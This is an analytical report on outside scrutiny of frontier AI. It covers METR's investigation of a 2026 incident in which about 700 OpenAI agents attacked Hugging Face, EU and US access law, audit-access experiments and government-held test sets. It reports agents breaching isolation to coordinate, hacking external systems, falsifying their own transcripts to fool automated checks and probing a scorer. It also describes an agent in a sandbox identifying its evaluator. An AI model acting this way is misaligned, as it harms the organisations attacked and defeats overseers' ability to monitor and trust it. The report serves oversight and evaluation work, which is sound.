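METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved most of these sources. OpenAI investigated the same events, so the two accounts can be compared. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes METR's investigation as the only external one.

According to METR's report, two of its staff members and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had improvised during training since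 May and attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work in general.

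Shared information was the most serious problem at first. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of the agents' messages, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact actions that had produced them.

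The additional data changed the findings. METR did not learn until its third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such falsifications. Those METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had also copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over a system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but if they had, both investigations could have been misled. The two teams depended on the same material, as did the biologists who saw mesosomes through different microscopes.

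METR's tools introduced another risk. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This OpenAI model had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR warned that its picture of the agents might be too charitable as a result, and that it might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied.

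The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn their impressions of the agents. These conversations helped the investigators understand the data, but could also have passed the company's assumptions on to them. Shared test items were a much less important source of shared error, since METR was reconstructing events rather than scoring a model.

METR had no fee to lose, but it writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. A developer that chooses its evaluators can therefore exert pressure without paying them. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of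 agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

OpenAI's control of publication limited what readers could check. METR's private report included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so METR paraphrased others. But METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, according to *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong.

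Despite these limits, METR established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR had the messages and traced a sample to their authors, so these findings did not rest on OpenAI's summary of events. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than previously believed.

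METR also reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and its August report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They could already calculate the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting a flag the wrong way.

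The reports also seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two may have meant different logs. Still, neither difference would have appeared if METR had merely repeated OpenAI's account, so the commenter's verdict seems too harsh.

Readers should be more careful where OpenAI's and METR's reports agree. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called the two efforts "parallel investigations", but OpenAI writes that METR's work informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Both found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated checks. However, both drew on records from the same systems. METR also relied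 on a model that tended to excuse the agents, and METR's first search for deception had missed the falsified transcripts. The conclusion may well be right, but the second report adds much less support than a separate investigation would.

Only OpenAI has assessed what caused the behaviour. It attributes the behaviour partly to training that rewarded similar shortcuts, and METR had agreed not to examine the causes. METR estimates that a full investigation, which would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

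## A legal right of access to models

After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to show it, and OpenAI could have shown it nothing. A law can remove that choice by giving someone outside the company a right to examine a developer's models. The European Union has gone furthest toward this. It has a voluntary code under which developers appoint their own evaluators, and the European Commission also has the legal power to examine a model itself.

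### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for testing general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has systemic risk. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, developers must evaluate these models by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that the models may create. The text of these two duties doesn't mention outside evaluators, although the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*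 describes their involvement as a key element of assessing and reducing risk.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet the Act's duties. A developer may sign and follow it, or show in some other way that it meets those duties. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

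Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, a developer that has signed must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before its release, in addition to running its own tests. The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. But the developer appoints the evaluator, and the appendix has no rule on who pays. A single fee needn't amount to financial dependence, so a developer can presumably pay the evaluator it has picked.

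The developer owes evaluators broad access, but much of it only "as appropriate", and the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They should also get relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

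One clause bars the developer from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts or the model's answers to them without the evaluators' express permission. A developer that could read an evaluator's questions might train its next model on them, even by accident, and the evaluator's test would then be contaminated in the same way as the developer's own.

The Code is more cautious about publication. Evaluators who need commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. Developers must publish a summary of their report on a model, with a high-level description of the results, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information first.

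A developer can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The new model can score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

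This exemption makes sense for a minor variant of an old model, since few people would want scarce evaluators to spend a month on it. But the developer runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison. If poor elicitation hides a new capability, the same error exempts the model from the external test that might have caught it. New frontier models usually won't qualify, because they score well above their predecessors. The danger is that a model could gain a hazardous skill without improving much on the benchmarks, and so be exempt.

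The Code also excuses a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. A developer without an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Competent evaluators are so few that a developer could easily fail to find one in good faith. But the developer sets the terms of the work, so it may also be excused if its terms are so restrictive that every good evaluator turns them down. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could narrow the excuse. It is developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026.

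The timing of assessments leaves another gap. The chapter requires the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, but during development it calls for "lighter-touch" tests that need not meet the appendix's standards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so the routine requirement might not have brought in an outside evaluator before the attack.

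### The Commission's own power

Article 92 of the Act comes much closer to a true right of access. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and may demand access through the model's interface or other technical means, including its source code.

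Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, where necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

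Under Article 92, the Commission chooses the experts. It can recruit them through an open call, draw on a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use public procurement. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. The Commission also pays panel members for tasks they carry out at the AI Office's request, so their fees don't come from the company under examination.

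When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It may look further back but doesn't have to, so an expert who left a developer 18 months ago could be judged independent and might still share that company's beliefs about which tests matter. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, criticised similar criteria in the draft as too narrow and weak.

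The Commission can choose whether to use these powers, so no model is guaranteed an Article 92 evaluation, whereas the Code's weaker form of assessment is supposed to happen before every major release. Article 92 also does not require publication of the results, so readers may never learn whether the Commission's experts agree with a developer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before that, European bodies depended on developers offering them access. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranked the new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

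The Commission has used its powers gently so far. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and how they protect their models from theft. The answers should show whether "adequate access" under the Code gives evaluators much access in practice.

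In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that formal investigations could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after gaining the power to examine models, the Commission was still relying on the two developers' own accounts of these incidents.

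Part of the reason is that the AI Office prefers technical discussions with developers and treats its formal powers as a fallback when discussions don't suffice. Staffing may also limit what it can do. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had backed a safety unit of 100. An understaffed regulator has to hire outside experts, and few of those available have not worked with a developer.

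Lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches. It exempts research activities, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October. If those experts are right, the Commission could lack authority over the stage of development when the most serious failures of 2026 occurred.

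### American laws and proposals

In the United States, outside access still depends mostly on developers' consent. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They also mention audit laws in New York City and California, but those cover hiring software and companion chatbots used by children.

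Three proposals in Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the government would get its evidence.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Their access would resemble the employee-level access that the European Commission can demand, but they would already be there when a problem began. The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer waiting for approval has a strong reason to provide whatever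 the regulator requests, but less reason to volunteer unfavorable information. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require audits of frontier companies, but its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor might have wide access but no agreed standard to apply.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is already in operation, but it is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies hire the auditors themselves, as they do under the European Code. An auditor who is refused a record can complain or resign, but has no legal right under the Accord to see it.

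### What access is worth as evidence

People who favour mandates usually assume that evaluators with more access will find more problems. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) supports this assumption. It describes an "auditing game" in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that a language model had been trained to pursue. Teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to the interface did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the game can't show which kind of access mattered. One team's failure is also weak evidence that the interface is never enough.

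Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access more systematically. They used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task, instead of a human auditor, and varied its access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to the numerical scores behind that answer, to the activations in the model's hidden layers, which are the successive stages of its computation. Data was the number of queries or transcripts available to the probe, and compute was the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times.

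| Audit task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Average error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with more queries (for larger probes) and by 0.02–0.10 with a larger probe |
| Detect that the developer has returned the model's response to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Detection score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | More queries help up to about 100 per model; a larger probe rarely helps |
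| Detect lies told by a language model | 4 open-weight models with 24–72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 on average, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

The detection score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

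Access hardly mattered for measuring the gap between groups, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate it by asking more questions. For lie detection, data could partly replace access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts. How much data could replace access varied between models, and on Mistral's model extra data could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

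The manipulation task bears most directly on whether an evaluator can trust what a developer provides. In this task, the dishonest developer picks a similar query that produces the opposite answer and reports that answer instead. A probe that saw only the answer could do no better than guess. Access to hidden layers helped because they contain traces of the query the model processed. The average of about 0.69 includes results from tiny probes and very few queries, so a well-equipped auditor would do better. Even so, an evaluator who sees only answers has little defence against a developer who substitutes them.

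More access does not protect an evaluator from every error. With full access and all the data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. The detectors for Llama and Mistral fell to around chance on one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. More data often made these results worse, probably because the detectors had learned features specific to the lies they were trained on. A developer and an evaluator who trained their detectors on the same examples could therefore both clear a model that lies in some other way, however much access they had.

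These experiments are quite different from a dangerous-capability test. The first two tasks used toy classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used a benchmark of labelled lies. None varied access to a version without safeguards, which matters most for measuring what a would-be poisoner could learn from a model. Still, the experiments suggest that a law should specify data and computing power along with access, as the European Code already does, at least in general terms.

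Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, examines the company more broadly and relies less on its statements. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification. The access available under Article 92 could support a good level 2 audit. A right to see records would not by itself get an auditor to level 4, the only level meant to rule out serious deception, because the company could alter the records before the auditor saw them.

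### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to resist a right of access. Goyal and colleagues note that even people using an ordinary interface have worked out features of a model's design, extracted training data, trained rival models on its answers and found ways around its safeguards. Deeper access would add to these risks. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model anywhere without its safeguards, and each additional evaluator has an account that an attacker might take over. Developers also worry that evaluators who visit several companies will carry commercial secrets between them, and the records evaluators examine may contain users' personal information.

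European law tries to address these concerns by setting conditions on access. The Code requires evaluators to have suitable security procedures and allows developers to run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights. Experts appointed by the Commission must keep confidential information secret and maintain their own security throughout the appointment. The trade-secret objection therefore seems weaker against a regulator's experts than against a private firm with several developers as clients, though the theft objection applies to both.

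Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, so that the weights never leave. This protects the model well, but the evaluator then has to trust the developer's machines, and the developer may be able to watch the tests. The Commission can require the developer to switch off the logs, which would keep the evaluators' questions private but also remove records that a security team needs to catch a thief. A separate log held by the Commission might satisfy both sides if the Commission could keep it secure.

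The experiments suggest another compromise. If one hidden layer provides nearly all the benefit for a particular audit, the developer needn't give access to the rest, and for some audits a larger allowance of queries may be enough instead. Cryptography might eventually help too. *Trustless Audits Without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) describes a method by which a company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and data, then proves facts about them without revealing either. The paper demonstrates the method on models far smaller than frontier systems. Such a proof can establish that an auditor's result concerns a particular model, but not that the auditor chose a good test.

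### Which shared errors a mandate removes

The clearest benefit of a mandate is that the developer can no longer refuse access. The Commission's experts also depend less on the developer's goodwill than METR does, which admitted that concern about future access had affected its judgement in drafting. Evaluators appointed under the Code benefit much less, because a developer that dislikes their report can appoint someone else next time.

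| Correlation source | Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | AI Act, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and access | Wider access, but the developer first judges what is appropriate | The Commission specifies the access, but the developer created the records |
| Test items | Evaluators can write their own, but may also receive the developer's | Experts can write their own and keep them private |
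| Methods and tools | Developer and evaluator may use the same methods | Experts can choose different methods |
| People | Little change | Checks on recent contracts help slightly |
| Model behaviour | Access to internals may help | Access to internals may help |
| Payment | No rule on fees in the appendix | The Commission pays its panel members |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer chooses | The Commission chooses |
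| Control of publication | The developer publishes a summary | No duty to publish in the article |

Under either route, the evaluator still depends on facts that the developer supplies. A legal right to OpenAI's transcripts would not by itself have revealed that the first batch was incomplete, which METR discovered only by checking a random sample of messages. The Commission's power to enter the systems that host a model could help, because its experts could draw such samples themselves. They would still miss anything that the developer had never recorded or that the agents had falsified.

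Access can even create new errors that the evaluator shares with the developer. An evaluator that once tested a model from outside with its own questions may now receive the developer's test sets, past results and explanations, and start from the same assumptions. In the worked example, the independent evaluator with poor access catches 30% of the capabilities the developer missed. With good access it catches 70%, but if it repeats the developer's result half the time, it catches only 35%, and most of the mandate's benefit is lost.

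Evaluators can reduce this risk by running their own tests and recording their conclusions before they read the developer's results. They will need the developer's information later to find out why the two sets of results differ or whether a software fault caused a strange score. A mandate could require this order with little added burden, but neither Appendix 3.5 nor Article 92 does.

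## Test sets held by governments

If an external evaluator takes its questions from the developer or from a public benchmark, a flawed question will mislead both the evaluator and the developer, even when the evaluator has full access to the model. A government-held test set, which a public body writes or keeps and does not show to developers, is meant to prevent this.

A test set held by a government can have three properties that people often confuse. The items are secret, so the developer can't train a model on them. The developer neither wrote the items nor paid for them, so its ideas about what is dangerous didn't shape the questions. And the holder runs the test, so the developer can't misreport the score or pick the most flattering of several runs. A test can have any of these properties without the others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues,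 2025) describes four ways to produce a test: a government can write it, work with a contractor, give a grant to a third party, or leave the job to AI companies. All four could produce secret items, so secrecy alone doesn't show who wrote the test or who will run it.

### How a known test misleads everyone who uses it

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into training data: copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, practice sets with similar items, and deliberate inclusion by people who want a higher score. Developers commonly filter out text that overlaps heavily with a benchmark, but paraphrases can get through. Once a model has learned the answers, its score will be inflated no matter who runs the test.

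*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found extreme cases among base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers and in one case with a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The adjusted score is a lower bound, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. Its adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% is the share of problems it had not reproduced.

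Developers can also tune a model to a known test without training on the test's own items, for example by training on similar ones. To look for this, Lo and Lo built MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated their comparison of scores on the original and altered tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

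Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also seemed to reflect marking rules that nobody had given it. One task was to harmonise a tune in four parts. When asked to list its instructions, the model included all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checked, though none of them were in the instructions. The program was hidden from the model during the task, which is much weaker protection than keeping it from the people who collect training data.

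In a dangerous-capability test, these errors are mostly false alarms. In the worked example, one alarm has a likelihood ratio of 7, and two independent alarms have a combined ratio of 49. If the second assessor repeats the first one's result half the time, the combined ratio falls to 10.8. If a model fails a test despite having seen the answers, that is, if anything, stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. Keeping test items secret therefore adds more credibility to alarms about capability than to all-clear reports. All-clear reports gain more from secrecy in tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model trained on the known requests may still comply with new ones.

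Checking for contamination afterwards is not a dependable remedy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of model access and stages of training.

### Writing fresh items to check old ones

A more direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, then a standard benchmark of school mathematics. Human annotators wrote the new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Its 1,205 problems matched the old ones in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

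The researchers checked that the new problems weren't harder than the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. A model that did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k had therefore probably learned something specific to GSM8k. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set at almost every size.

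The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models reasoned well enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. A small drop is therefore good evidence that a model has the skill, but the model may still have trained on the old problems.

Later studies have used other kinds of fresh material. In 2025 the MathArena project tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place, and found strong signs of contamination in the older 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instead generated new problems, then tested whether three frontier models could fill in hidden parts of items. A model that has memorised an item can often supply a part that nobody could work out from the rest. The models filled in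 the hidden parts correctly much less often on the new problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some correctly, perhaps because the generated answer options followed a pattern.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A developer can have access to test items even if they are new and unpublished. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of difficult, unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known.

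In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark, including solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on it. Epoch planned a holdout set, which later consisted of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from having a test without training on it, for example by using the scores to choose among versions of a model. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing power, better tools or a different subset of problems. The lower score is therefore not evidence of cheating. But readers could not judge how far to trust the December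 score, because the test had an undisclosed funder with access to the answers.

When Epoch tested a Google model on FrontierMath, the problems were secret from Google, which had not paid for them. OpenAI, by contrast, had funded the problems, could see most of them and ran the test itself for the score it announced. Secrecy and independence therefore have to be checked separately for each developer whose model is tested.

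### Face recognition at NIST

The longest-running precedent for a government-held test set comes from face recognition, an older branch of AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000 and has accepted new entries continuously since 2017.

A developer sends NIST its algorithm as a compiled program, built to an interface that NIST publishes. The developer first runs the program on a small set of sample images so that NIST can confirm that the program behaves the same way on government machines. NIST staff then run it on photographs that the developer never sees, including visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. NIST keeps these "sequestered" images under its own control throughout.

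The program compares pairs of photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. NIST counts how often the program wrongly matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. It publishes these error rates, good or bad, under the developer's name. Developers pay no fee and can submit a new version every few months.

Because NIST holds the images, it can also ask questions that developers have not asked. In a 2019 report on demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images. When comparing two photographs, the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces more often than white ones, in many cases 10 to 100 times as often. A customer who relied on a single overall accuracy figure could easily have missed this difference.

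NIST tests algorithms rather than the cameras, settings and staff of a particular police force, so a good result doesn't guarantee good performance in use. A developer that submits often can also learn from the published scores which changes help on NIST's photographs, and tune its software to them without seeing the photographs. But NIST has the whole program on its own computers. To offer the same arrangement, a frontier developer would have to hand over its model's weights.

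### What governments hold for frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems for skills in areas including chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, and dozens of tests, but its report on frontier trends included only a representative part of its full suite of tasks. In 2024 AISI argued that state evaluators can use national-security expertise that others lack. This seems right for biological weapons, where the most informative questions may be too dangerous to publish.

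AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks, and this one imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find.

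A model starts on an attacker's machine, connected to the network but without a login for it. It has to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and it gets no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

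AISI also found a mistake in its own setup. According to the technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a misconfigured router let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range was easier than a real target in other ways. No human or AI defenders responded to alarms, an important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the models' own safeguards were disabled.

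AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's models had almost certainly not trained on Zero Energy, because AISI had built it privately and these were the first tests. The router fault was AISI's own, so it can't have distorted OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably faced the same router, never got in, so the fault did not make the range easy for every model. The result is strong, separate evidence of a large jump in skill, but weaker evidence that the models meet the definition of "Critical", because the hardened target had an opening its builders did not intend.

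Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a third set of tests, which used challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite". AISI's and Irregular's tests therefore both show the jump, but they leave more doubt about the most difficult targets.

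The US centre works on a smaller scale. It recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models combined public benchmarks with private ones the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies. In July 2026 it and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyberattacks.

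| Test | Had the developer seen the items? | Had the developer paid for them? | Who ran the test? | Did the items pass through the developer's systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 score of December 2024 | Most of them | Yes | OpenAI | Yes |
| GSM1k | No | No | The authors | Yes, for closed models |
| NIST face recognition | No | No | NIST | No |
| Zero Energy | No | No | AISI | Probably, as the models worked through the range |

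### Leaks, hidden mistakes and ageing

To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies. They believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a small number of problems in case the rest leaked. If a later model does much better on the problems already sent than on those held back, a leak is the likely cause. The European Code's ban on storing evaluators' prompts addresses the same risk by contract. A government can avoid the risk with models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, by running them on its own machines.

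AI agents can also find out about a test while taking it. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In some cyber tests, AISI leaves internet access on because a human attacker would have it. An agent with that access could look up published descriptions of a cyber range or send details of it out.

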